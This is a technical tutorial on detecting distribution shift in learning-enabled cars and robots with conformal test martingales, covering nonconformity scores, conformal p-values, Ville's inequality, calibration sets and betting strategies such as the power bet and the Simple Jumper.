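# Monitoring learning-enabled systems with conformal test martingales and sequential change detection

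## What the monitor has to do and the statistics it rests on

A learning-enabled system is a machine, such as a car or a robot, in which a trained model does part of the perception, planning or control. Engineers test the model before release, but only under the conditions they thought to record, and under other conditions it can fail badly without any sign. Run-time monitoring checks, while the machine operates, whether the data reaching the model still resemble data from normal operation. Conformal test martingales are one statistical tool for doing this. They belong to sequential change detection, the branch of statistics that deals with data that arrive one observation at a time and whose distribution changes at an unknown time. Their main advantage is a limit on false alarms that holds however long the monitor runs and whatever the distribution of the normal data.

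### A braking car in heavier rain

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) worked through a simple case in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h has to stop behind a stationary car roughly 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, 20 of them a second, and a controller turns distance and speed into a braking force. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The network's average error on test images was 0.56 metres, and in a sample run the car stopped 1.98 metres short of the obstacle.

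The next tests used heavier rain. In one run, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds, the distance error rose to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. The rain changed only the images and did not make the simulated road more slippery, and the controller braked correctly for the wrong distance it was given.

The car cannot notice this directly because it does not know the true distance, but it does have the images. The monitor receives each frame, computes a number for how poorly the frame matches the training images, and compares that number with those it computed earlier for 2,040 further images from light rain. Those images are nominal data, meaning data recorded while the system worked as intended. The sample of nominal data that a monitor keeps for comparison is its reference set, or calibration set. An alarm should make the car switch to a different controller or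 hand over to a human supervisor. Where there is more time, the response can be slower. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) mentions retraining the model, collecting more data and human review.

Liu and colleagues also say that a useful monitor must keep false alarms rare no matter how long it runs, and must react quickly whenever a change occurs. The change seldom comes at the start. A camera lens, for example, may work for months before it degrades. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by never raising an alarm or by raising one constantly.

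### Why judging each frame alone fails

The obvious design turns each frame's number into a p-value, here the share of reference images that look at least as strange as the new one, and raises an alarm when the p-value is small. With a cut-off of 0.01, about one nominal frame in a hundred triggers an alarm by construction. At 20 frames a second, or 1,200 a minute, ordinary driving in light rain produces about 12 false alarms a minute. These would probably come in clumps because neighbouring frames look alike, but the average rate would be the same.

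Even the strictest rule that 2,040 reference images allow, which flags a frame only if it is stranger than every one of them, raises about 35 false alarms an hour, because it flags a nominal frame with probability 1/2,041. It also misses any change that makes frames only moderately strange. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the same problem in data streams generally, where an error rate that is tolerable for one observation adds up over thousands, and lowering it causes real anomalies to be missed too.

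A single odd frame may not mean that conditions have changed. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's light-rain runs, the p-values dropped as the car approached a speed-limit sign that the scoring network could not reproduce well, and recovered once the car had passed it. A sign differs from a change in the weather mainly in how long its effect lasts, and the car should not give up its controller over something so brief.

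The usual remedy is a threshold band, which is a limit on the score that can be fixed or vary with the time step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the limit. Engineers can set the limit from whole nominal runs instead of single frames, so that most nominal runs never cross it.

The alternative is to accumulate evidence across frames. Suppose twelve p-values in a row are below 0.5 but none is below 0.01. The cut-off rule raises no alarm, yet if nothing had changed and the p-values were independent, the probability of twelve in a row below 0.5 would be 1 in 4,096. A monitor that combines weak evidence can detect a change that no single frame reveals, and it can tolerate one bad frame. It must combine the evidence in a way that keeps the chance of a false alarm under control however long it runs, which requires a few definitions.

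### Scores, p-values and exchangeability

A nonconformity score is a number that measures how unusual an observation is relative to nominal data. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) give the simple example of the average distance from an observation to its nearest neighbours in a stored sample. If a robot's motor normally draws between 2.0 and 2.2 amperes, a reading of 3.0 has a score of 0.8, its distance from the nearest stored reading. Almost any function can serve as a score. A poor choice makes the monitor detect changes late or miss them, but it does not by itself cause extra false alarms, because the monitor uses only the score's rank and not its size.

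That rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the conformal p-value. Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the scores of all observations so far, the newest included. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, defines

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n \, \#\{i : s_i = s_n\}}{n},$$

where # means "the number of" and $\theta_n$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Take four earlier scores of 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a new score of 5. One score is larger and two are equal, the new one counting as equal to itself, so the p-value is $(1 + 2\theta_n)/5$, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Had the new score been 9, nothing would exceed it and the p-value would be $\theta_n/5$, at most 0.2. With only five observations the evidence cannot be much stronger than that.

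The random number $\theta_n$ breaks ties. For example, a camera with its lens cap on delivers identical black frames with identical scores. Every p-value would then be the same without $\theta_n$, but the random number spreads them evenly over the interval, as it should when nothing is changing. Some papers, including *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), count smaller scores instead of larger ones, so a small p-value marks a small score, and the reader has to check in each paper which end of the scale indicates a strange observation.

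For the p-values to behave predictably, the data must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent data. When cards are dealt from a shuffled pack, each red card makes the next one slightly less likely to be red, yet every order of the cards is equally probable. Camera frames from a car approaching an obstacle are not exchangeable, because the obstacle grows from frame to frame, which makes the frames more likely to occur in that order than in reverse. Sensor data often violate exchangeability in this way even when nothing is wrong, and this causes much of the practical difficulty with these monitors.

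If the observations are exchangeable, successive conformal p-values, each ranked among all the observations so far, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are uniform because the newest of $n$ exchangeable scores is equally likely to take any of the $n$ places in the ranking. They are also independent, even though they all draw on the same growing pool of scores. Volkhonskiy and colleagues credit the proof to a 2003 paper by Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman. A monitor can therefore check whether a stream of numbers looks uniform, which is easier than testing camera images directly, because nobody can write down the distribution of the images.

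A monitor that ranks each observation against a fixed reference set, rather than among all the observations so far, needs a correction. The braking car's monitor, for example, ranked every frame against the same set of images. Such a set is never perfectly representative, and all later p-values share its bias. Liu and colleagues point out that a monitor that learns to bet on this bias can accumulate evidence of a change when nothing has changed.

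### Wealth and Ville's inequality

The accumulation works like a gambler's money in a fair game. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler who has 1 euro and bets half of it on a fair coin at even odds will have either 1.50 or 0.50 euros after the toss, which average to 1 euro.

The monitor bets on the next p-value instead of a coin. Before each observation arrives, it fixes a betting function, a nonnegative function of the p-value that averages 1 when p-values are uniform. The monitor's wealth starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by the function's value. One function that Volkhonskiy and colleagues try equals 1.5 if the p-value is below one half and 0.5 otherwise. After p-values of 0.03, 0.40 and 0.70, the wealth is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.13, too little to suggest a change. The twelve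 low p-values in a row described earlier, which take 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second, raise the wealth from 1 to 1.5 to the twelfth power, or about 130. The wealth process that comes from betting against the uniformity of conformal p-values is called a conformal test martingale.

Vovk demonstrates the effect of order with the USPS dataset, 9,298 images of handwritten digits whose order is known not to be exchangeable. A conformal test martingale ended with a wealth of 4.71 × 10¹⁸ on the images in their original order and 0.0142 on the same images in random order. The low wealth in the second case may also be a drawback, because it must grow about 7,000-fold before it reaches 100.

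The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. If α is 0.01, the threshold is 100. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

Let $M_t$ be the wealth at time $t$ and let $T$ be the first time it reaches 1/α, with $T$ infinite if it never does. Now have the gambler stop at time $T$, keep the money and place no more bets. The decision to stop uses only results already known, so every bet actually placed is still fair, and the expected wealth at any fixed time $N$ is still 1. If $T \le N$, the gambler holds at least 1/α at time $N$. Otherwise the gambler holds some amount that is not negative. Therefore

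$$1 = \mathbb{E}\left(M_{\min(T,N)}\right) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(T \le N),$$

and so $P(T \le N) \le \alpha$. This is true for every $N$ and the bound does not grow with $N$, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is also at most α.

The same argument shows how much room the bound leaves. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, keep the terms that the proof throws away. With $b = 1/\alpha$ they obtain

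$$1 = b\,P(T \le N) + V + D + R.$$

$V$ is the expected overshoot, the amount by which wealth jumps past the threshold (the twelfth win above takes it from 86 to 130). $D$ is the total expected loss from bets that are worse than fair, and is zero for a true martingale. $R$ is the expected wealth left at time $N$ in runs that have not crossed. All three push the real false-alarm probability below α. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, regard the overshoot as a minor effect and the inequality as quite tight in practice. $R$ can matter more on a short drive, when most runs still have wealth left, but it shrinks as the monitor keeps running.

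### Why repeated looking costs nothing

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst looks once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. If the analyst looks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, each extra look raises the probability of a false positive, and the braking car's monitor would look 1,200 times a minute. Ramdas and colleagues cite a psychology study on "power posing" whose lead author later disowned its conclusion, partly because the team had checked for the effect after about 25 subjects and then after further batches of 10, 7 and 5.

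For any one fixed time, the bound on wealth is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as the version that holds uniformly in time. The proof treats "wealth reaches 100 at some point" as a single event instead of adding up a risk for each look. A gambler who checks the balance after every bet and leaves when it looks best still has an expected final balance of at most 1. Wealth carries losses forward, so a lucky streak must first make up for earlier bad bets, whereas the cut-off rule is applied to each frame separately.

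Such a guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at all times at once, so an engineer can check the wealth after every observation and stop at any point. Suppose the engineer plans a one-hour test drive, finds the wealth at 40 at the end, and continues for a second hour. The probability of a false alarm over the whole drive is still at most 1 per cent, provided the data are exchangeable. An ordinary test would not guarantee this. The guarantee also extends beyond martingales to e-processes, which are nonnegative processes whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time when nothing has changed.

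*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality covers stopping or continuing with a given martingale, but does not by itself justify switching to another one along the way. An engineer who resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls too low, and keeps the threshold at 100, starts a new game with its own 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. Running several games at once also adds risk. Vovk and colleagues run three martingales on different splits of their data and raise an alarm when any of them passes 100, so they bound the false-alarm probability at 3 per cent.

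### Where the methods came from

Jean Ville introduced martingales into probability theory in his 1939 doctoral thesis. His inequality, which he called the theorem of gamblers' ruin, implies that a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's whole capital. In the following decades, Joseph Doob made martingales a standard tool in probability theory and, according to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), removed their original connection to betting.

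Change detection developed separately, in the 1920s and 1930s, when statisticians wanted to detect that a factory's production process had gone "out of control". In 1954 Page introduced CUSUM, a statistic that keeps the strongest evidence for a change over all its possible starting times. In the 1960s Shiryaev and Roberts developed a statistic that sums that evidence instead. In their standard form, these methods require knowing the distribution of the data both before and after the change, which is reasonable for bolt diameters but unrealistic for road video.

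Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman removed that requirement in 2003 by betting on conformal p-values, and in 2005 Ho made the first attempt to detect change points this way. Vovk mentions that a Microsoft Azure module uses the method to spot anomalies in time series. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) write in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that conformal test martingales and their relatives have been the main solution for more than two decades when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and unrestricted. They add that most of this work focused on controlling false alarms and studied detection speed only in simulations.

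## Turning sensor data into scores and p-values

Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any score, so the choice of score mainly affects which changes the monitor can detect and how quickly. A camera frame contains many thousands of numbers, and the monitor has to reduce them to one score before the next frame arrives. Distance to the nearest stored observation, which worked for the motor current, is impractical for camera frames because the monitor would have to keep the whole training set in memory and search it for every frame. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore trained neural networks to do the comparison.

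### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train both on nominal images until the rebuilt images are close to the originals. The score of a new image is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. Engineers hope the network can rebuild only the kind of image it was trained on, so that heavy rain or an unfamiliar road sign produces a large error.

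Cai and Koutsoukos used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over lists instead of a single list. For each frame, their monitor draws several lists, decodes them and computes a p-value from each. The braking car's frames are 50 milliseconds apart, which leaves time for ten draws (about 37 milliseconds) but not twenty (75 milliseconds). Cai and Koutsoukos treat the ten p-values as independent, but they come from the same frame. One odd nominal frame can make all ten small at once, and multiplying the ten bets then exaggerates the evidence.

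A small reconstruction error does not prove that an image is normal. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders. Suppose all nominal points lie on a diagonal line, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the network stores only each point's position along the line. The network rebuilds every nominal point perfectly, but it does the same for a distant anomaly such as (1000, 1000). Larger, nonlinear networks can behave the same way beyond the edge of their training data. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and found an artificial image that resembled none of the three but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. They did not find such images for every choice of digits or every random starting point, so a network that passes a few checks may still have the fault.

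Real images from outside the nominal classes can also go undetected. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) used the same three digits in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* They explain that the network may rebuild a handwritten 1 well because the 1 lies close to the space that the nominal digits span together. Their remedy is to train on deliberately disturbed nominal images as well, and to penalize the network when its output stays close to the disturbed version. The guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training.

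A monitor that bets on ranks offers some protection against abnormal images with unusually low errors, which a simple upper limit on the error would miss. An error of 0.014 is lower than every reference score, so its p-value is close to 1. A long run of p-values near 1 is as suspicious as a long run near 0, and a betting function that increases the martingale when p-values are large would detect it. An abnormal image with an ordinary error is harder to detect.

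### Distance from a centre

Deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD, uses a network to map each image to a point in a smaller space, without rebuilding the image. Training pulls the points from nominal images towards a fixed centre. The score is the squared distance from that centre.

A network could meet this training objective perfectly but uselessly by mapping every image to the centre. To prevent this, the designer leaves constant terms and bounded activation functions out of the network, and sets the centre to the network's average output before this training begins. Cai and Koutsoukos also started from the weights of an autoencoder. At run time, computing the score takes one pass through the network, or about 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 milliseconds for the car's distance-estimating network. The score reflects any change that moves the images' outputs nearer to the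 centre or farther from it, but not one that only moves them around the centre at the same distance.

### Scores from the model being monitored

Some scores use the monitored model's own output or internal state. A classifier gives each class $y$ a probability $f_y$, and the entropy

$$-\sum_y f_y \log f_y$$

measures how undecided it is. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor this number and estimate its normal distribution from held-out images, which need no labels.

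Entropy takes almost no computation, but it requires a model that outputs probabilities, and the braking car's distance network does not output them. It also misses confident mistakes. If a classifier starts labelling stop signs as speed-limit signs with 98 per cent confidence, the entropy stays at 0.11.

For robots, the monitored model is usually a policy, which turns observations into actions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compute two scores. The first uses a method called random network distillation, in which two small networks receive the policy's internal summary of the camera image. One network has fixed random weights, and the other has been trained to reproduce its output on data from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and larger for new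 ones.

The second score is the entropy of the policy's actions. The policy proposes a batch of action sequences for the same observation, and the score measures how widely they spread. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because a robot may pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. The proposals then have a large variance but form two tight groups, so their entropy is low. The drawback is that the policy must generate many proposals at each step.

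*SAFE* (2025) compares scores of these types on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its own score comes from a small network trained on the model's internal features from successful and failed runs. The table shows the percentage chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, averaged over simulated tests, where guessing would give 50.

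| Score | What it needs at run time | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean of stored features, scaled by their spread | Mean and covariance of the features | 80 | 67 |
| Angle-based distance to the nearest stored features | The stored features | 81 | 74 |
| Random network distillation | Two small networks | 75 | 66 |
| Entropy of clustered actions | Ten proposed actions per step | 69 | 69 |
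| Learned failure score | One small network | 81 | 78 |

The plain distances do about as well as the learned score on familiar tasks, but their performance drops more on new tasks, probably because the stored features come from other tasks. The entropy of the model's own output tokens, the closest equivalent to classifier entropy, scored only 48 to 50 on familiar tasks and 54 to 58 on new ones. These figures measure how well a score separates whole runs, so they only roughly indicate how fast a betting monitor would react.

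### Why training data cannot serve as the reference set

A fitted model usually gives lower scores to its own training data than to new data of the same kind. The bias is extreme when the score is the distance to the nearest stored training image. Each stored image is at distance 0 from itself, so a new nominal image scores higher than all of them and always gets the smallest possible p-value. The martingale's wealth then grows even though the data distribution has not changed. An autoencoder has a milder version of the same bias.

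The remedy is to fit the score on one part of the nominal data and rank new observations against another. For the braking car, Cai and Koutsoukos used 8,160 images for training, then collected 2,040 calibration images in further simulations. In a second experiment, on steering, they randomly split 633 images into 506 for training and 127 for calibration. A random split is risky with video because nearly identical neighbouring frames can end up in different sets. The calibration frames then resemble the training frames more closely than frames from a new drive will. Keeping all frames from each drive in the same set avoids this.

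The scoring function must also stay fixed after training. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a popular Python library, do not apply one fixed function to new data. Where nominal data are scarce, they offer cross-validation as an alternative. The engineer fits several models, each without one portion of the data, and scores each portion with the model that did not use it. This uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it requires more training and generally gives a weaker guarantee.

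A monitor can avoid splitting the data if it treats old and new observations alike. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) scores each observation by its distance to the nearest other observation so far, and recomputes every score when a new observation arrives. No observation is compared with itself, so the new one does not score higher just because it is new. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general condition that the score function must not depend on the order of the data. The drawback is that recomputing the scores takes more work as the stream grows.

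### Coarse p-values and zeros

With a separate calibration set, Hennhöfer and colleagues define the p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores at least as large as the new one}\}}{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores}\}}.$$

The added 1 counts the new observation itself. With 127 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/128, or about 0.008, however strange the frame is. A rule that flags p-values below 0.005 would therefore never raise an alarm.

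The coarse scale limits how much a single frame can raise a betting monitor's wealth. One version of the power bet, a common betting function, multiplies wealth by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. At $p = 1/128$ the factor is 5.66, so wealth takes at least three frames to grow from 1 to 100. With 2,040 calibration images the largest factor is 22.6, and two frames are enough.

Coarse p-values also reduce wealth while nothing is changing. Averaged over the 128 possible p-values, the power bet multiplies wealth by 0.94 instead of 1, so expected wealth shrinks by about 6 per cent per frame. The random tie-breaking number from Vovk's definition removes this loss by spreading the p-value evenly between neighbouring steps. Without that number, the monitor must also avoid bets on large p-values, because the identical frames from a covered lens would all have a p-value of 1 and such a bet would keep winning. *Theoretical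 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* therefore restricts its theorem to betting functions that never increase with p.

Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the added 1 and divide the count by 127. A frame that is stranger than every calibration image then has a p-value of 0, which makes the power bet infinite. A nominal frame is this strange with probability 1/128, or once every 13 seconds on average at the steering experiment's 10 frames a second. A running product of bets then stays infinite. Replacing 0 with a tiny number such as 0.000001 does not help much, because the bet still multiplies the product by 500 and raises an alarm on one frame.

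The infinite payment is not an error in the betting function. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) notes that any decreasing betting function that cannot be improved is infinite at 0, since raising its value at a single point leaves its average unchanged. The infinite value is harmless as long as a p-value of 0 has probability zero, which counting the new observation ensures. Bar and colleagues instead use a bet that always pays between 0 and 2, but this limits wealth to at most doubling at each step.

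Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read arbitrarily small p-values from it. They warn that this gives up the guarantee. Beyond the largest calibration score, the curve is only a guess. Collecting more calibration data is safer. If the calibration set is fixed, its size limits the power of every distribution-free detector, as Kuang and Xia (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*.

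### What a score throws away

Suppose a warehouse robot parks near a charging dock every night, and its errors scatter equally in all directions. The score is its distance from the dock. Then a wheel wears down, and the robot always stops to the left of the dock, but the distribution of distances stays the same. The p-values therefore stay uniform, and no betting function can gain from them, even after a year.

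A cruder score, equal to 1 if the robot stops on the left and 0 if it stops on the right, would detect this quickly. With a large reference set and random tie-breaking, the p-values are uniform before the change and all fall below about one half afterwards. A bet that pays 2 when the p-value is below one half and nothing when it is above then doubles the wealth every night, taking it past 100 on the seventh.

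Bhattacharyya and Ramdas put this loss in general terms with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the most log-wealth per observation that a bettor can expect after the change. Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the distributions of the observations before and after the change, $P_0^s$ and $P_1^s$ for those of the score, and $H_s$ for the distribution of the p-value after the change, given an unlimited nominal reference set. With $U$ for the uniform distribution,

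$$D(H_s \,\|\, U) = D(P_1^s \,\|\, P_0^s) \le D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0).$$

The equality means that ranking loses none of the information in the score. The inequality, known as the data-processing inequality, means that a score can lose information about the change but cannot add any. For the parking robot, the right-hand side is log 2, or 0.69. The left-or-right score keeps all of it, while the distance score keeps none. A score that records only whether the robot stopped in the front-left quarter keeps 0.14, and at that rate wealth takes about 32 nights to reach 100.

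A score keeps all the information useful for detecting a change if and only if it determines the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable an observation is after the change than before, and the best possible bet multiplies wealth by it. Two observations with the same ratio call for the same bet, so a score can assign them the same value without losing useful information. In the robot's case, the ratio is 2 everywhere on the left and 0 everywhere on the right, so a one-bit score is enough.

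The likelihood ratio depends on the change, which the engineer usually does not know in advance. If a particular change is likely, such as heavier rain, the engineer can simulate it and train a classifier to tell rainy frames from nominal ones. An ideal classifier's output rises with the likelihood ratio, so it ranks frames the same way. But this score may detect other changes poorly.

### Learning the score while monitoring

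Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also propose adapting the score to an unknown change while the monitor runs. The monitor starts from an ordinary score and ranks each observation among all those so far. It divides the stream into short blocks and makes a histogram of each block's p-values. If a change makes the p-values cluster between 0.25 and 0.75, the histogram peaks in the middle, and the monitor moves the middle ranks to the top for the next block. New p-values that would have fallen in the middle are then large, so a simple bet on large values wins.

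This does not create false alarms, because the monitor chooses the new order before the next observation arrives, using only earlier p-values. If nothing has changed, the next observation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and relabelling the places does not alter that. Using the earlier observations themselves to choose the order would be unsafe. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that equals 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other, so that with continuous data each new observation would rank at the top.

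The method only rearranges ranks, so it cannot restore information that the original score discarded, and the parking robot's distance score would still be uninformative. The published schedule also adds histogram bars far too slowly to be useful. For a bounded false-alarm probability, the histogram has only one bar, which leaves the ranking unchanged, until the logarithm of the number of observations reaches 256. That takes more than 10¹¹¹ observations. An engineer could instead choose blocks of 200 observations and eight bars. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the proof of fast detection would not cover this choice.

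### Using several scores at once

Since every score misses something, an engineer may want to run several, such as reconstruction error, distance from a centre and action entropy, each with its own monitor. The false-alarm risks of the three monitors add up, but raising each threshold from 100 to 300 brings the total back to 1 per cent, regardless of how the scores depend on one another.

Averaging the three wealths and keeping the threshold at 100 looks better still. It is like splitting one euro equally among three games. If any single wealth reaches 300, the average is at least 100, so this rule never raises an alarm later than the rule with three thresholds of 300, and it can raise one earlier when several scores respond. The average is always at least a third of the wealth from betting only on the best score, had we known it in advance. For a bet that doubles its wealth at each step,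 making up that factor of three takes less than two extra observations.

The average keeps its guarantee only if each game remains fair given the history of all three. This condition holds when several betting functions are applied to the same p-values. It can fail when the p-values come from different scores, because each conformal wealth is fair only relative to its own earlier p-values. Choe and Ramdas show this with independent draws that equal 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. They stopped a conformal test martingale after the first five zeros in a row, a rule that depends on the data and not just on the p-values. The average wealth over 10,000 runs was 1.39, compared with 1 for a fair game, although the distribution had not changed. Even averaging repeated runs of one monitor can break the guarantee if the runs use different tie-breaking numbers.

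Choe and Ramdas make the average valid by first shrinking each wealth with a function they call an adjuster. Their default adjuster turns a wealth of 100 into about 4.5. One score would then need a wealth of roughly 32,000 to bring the average of three adjusted wealths to 100 by itself, compared with 300 under separate thresholds. Separate thresholds are therefore usually better for an engineer who only wants to bound the probability of a false alarm. Plain averaging is invalid here because each score is ranked against a finite sample. It would be valid if the nominal distribution of each score were known exactly and the observations were independent.

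Another option is to combine the scores into one number before ranking, for example by dividing each by its typical size on the training data and adding the results. This produces a single stream of p-values and no additional false alarms, but a change that affects only one score is harder to detect.

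## Betting against ordinary p-values

A monitor with a single stream of p-values needs a rule for betting on them. The bets described here are for monitors that rank each observation among all those so far, because ranking against a fixed reference set requires a penalised bet.

The monitor may use all earlier p-values to choose the betting function $f_n$, but must fix it before seeing $p_n$. Because the function is nonnegative and has an area of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, the wealth $S_n = S_{n-1} f_n(p_n)$ is then a martingale. Given the earlier p-values, $S_{n-1}$ and $f_n$ are already known and $p_n$ is still uniform, so

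$$\mathbb{E}(S_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}) = S_{n-1} \int_0^1 f_n(u)\,du = S_{n-1}.$$

The monitor must choose its bet before seeing the p-value. For example, one fair bet pays 2 if the p-value is below one half and nothing otherwise, and another does the reverse. A monitor that chose between them after seeing the p-value would double its wealth every time, even on ordinary data.

Fair bets can still be bad ones. Suppose the p-values after a change have density $q$. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, split the expected gain in log-wealth from a bet $f$ into two parts, which in the simplest case are

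$$\int_0^1 q(u) \log f(u)\,du = D(q \,\|\, U) - D(q \,\|\, f).$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler limit described earlier, and the second is the loss from a wrong guess, which is zero only if $f = q$. Each of the usual bets is therefore a guess about the distribution of the p-values after a change.

### The power bet

The oldest guess is that the p-values will become small. The power bet is

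$$f(p) = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1},$$

with κ between 0 and 1. Its area is 1 because $p^\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1 over the interval. With κ = 0.5 it is the bet $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ from the discussion of coarse p-values. The table follows six p-values towards a threshold of 20, which allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Observation | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
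| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 19.53 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 24.41 |

The alarm comes on the sixth observation. If the 0.64 had arrived last instead of first, wealth would have passed 20 on the fourth observation, but the final wealth would have been the same.

The bet breaks even at a p-value of 0.25, so it loses on three quarters of nominal observations. A single loss can at most halve the wealth, while a very small p-value can multiply it many times. A smaller κ makes the bet more extreme. With κ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 6.3 instead of 5, but a p-value of 0.64 leaves only 15 per cent of it. With κ = 0.9, the same p-values multiply the wealth by 1.43 and 0.94.

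The engineer rarely knows which κ will suit the change. The simple mixture avoids the choice by dividing the initial wealth evenly among all values of κ between 0 and 1:

$$M_n = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n \kappa p_i^{\kappa - 1}\,d\kappa.$$

The monitor can compute the integral from the number of p-values and the sum of their logarithms, so it does not have to follow infinitely many bets. For the six p-values in the table, the best single κ would have been 0.41, with a final wealth of 27.9. The mixture reaches 11.7 and raises no alarm yet, but a seventh p-value of 0.04 would take it to 28.7. In return, the mixture is much safer when the p-values are large. If every p-value were 1, the power bet with κ = 0.5 would lose half its wealth at each observation, while the mixture would still have 1/(n + 1) after n observations.

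Both bets miss changes that push p-values towards 1, because every power bet multiplies wealth by a smaller factor as p increases. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) describes a stream of noisy shapes whose noise diminishes over time, so that new examples look more typical than old ones. Dense fog could have a similar effect on a driving monitor by removing detail from the images, which makes them easier for an autoencoder to rebuild. Twenty p-values of 0.9 in a row are very unlikely if nothing has changed, yet they reduce the wealth of the power bet with κ = 0.5 from 1 to about 0.000003.

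### Linear bets and the Simple Jumper

A linear bet can profit from either direction. It has the form $1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$, where a negative slope ε wins on small p-values and a positive slope wins on large ones. Vovk and colleagues combine three such bets in an algorithm they call the Simple Jumper. It divides the initial wealth equally among three accounts, with slopes −1, 0 and 1. The account with slope 0 does not bet. For each new p-value, the algorithm

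1. takes 1 per cent of every account and shares the total equally among the three,
2. multiplies each account by its own bet,
3. adds the accounts together to get the wealth.

Suppose the first two p-values are both 0.1. The three bets pay 1.4, 1 and 0.6, so after the first p-value the accounts hold 0.467, 0.333 and 0.2. The total is still 1, because the gain and loss on the two opposite bets cancel. After the second p-value the accounts hold 0.651, 0.333 and 0.121, and the total is 1.106. The account that bets on small p-values now has the most money, so the algorithm as a whole bets more on them.

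The 1 per cent is the jump rate, $J = 0.01$. It ensures that every account has at least 1/300 of the total wealth before each bet, so the algorithm can change direction if small p-values give way to large ones. The twenty p-values of 0.9 that ruin the power bet raise the Simple Jumper's wealth to about 250. Because the bets are symmetric, it doesn't matter whether small or large p-values mark strange observations.

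The drawback is that a linear bet of this kind multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, however extreme the p-value. The Simple Jumper therefore needs at least fifteen observations to raise its capital from 1 to 100, whereas the power bet can do it in two or three if the reference set is large enough.

A common alternative is to use one slope and learn it while monitoring. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) uses the bet $1 + \eta(p - 0.5)$, where the slope η is between −2 and 2 and is chosen from past p-values. One simple rule divides the average of $p - 0.5$ over the past p-values by the average of its square, which gives approximately the slope that would have maximized wealth on those p-values. If these averages are −0.1 and 0.08, η is −1.25. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies wealth by 1.5, and one of 0.9 halves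 it. The slope should stay slightly inside the limits, because a single p-value of 0 when η = 2, or of 1 when η = −2, would reduce wealth to zero permanently.

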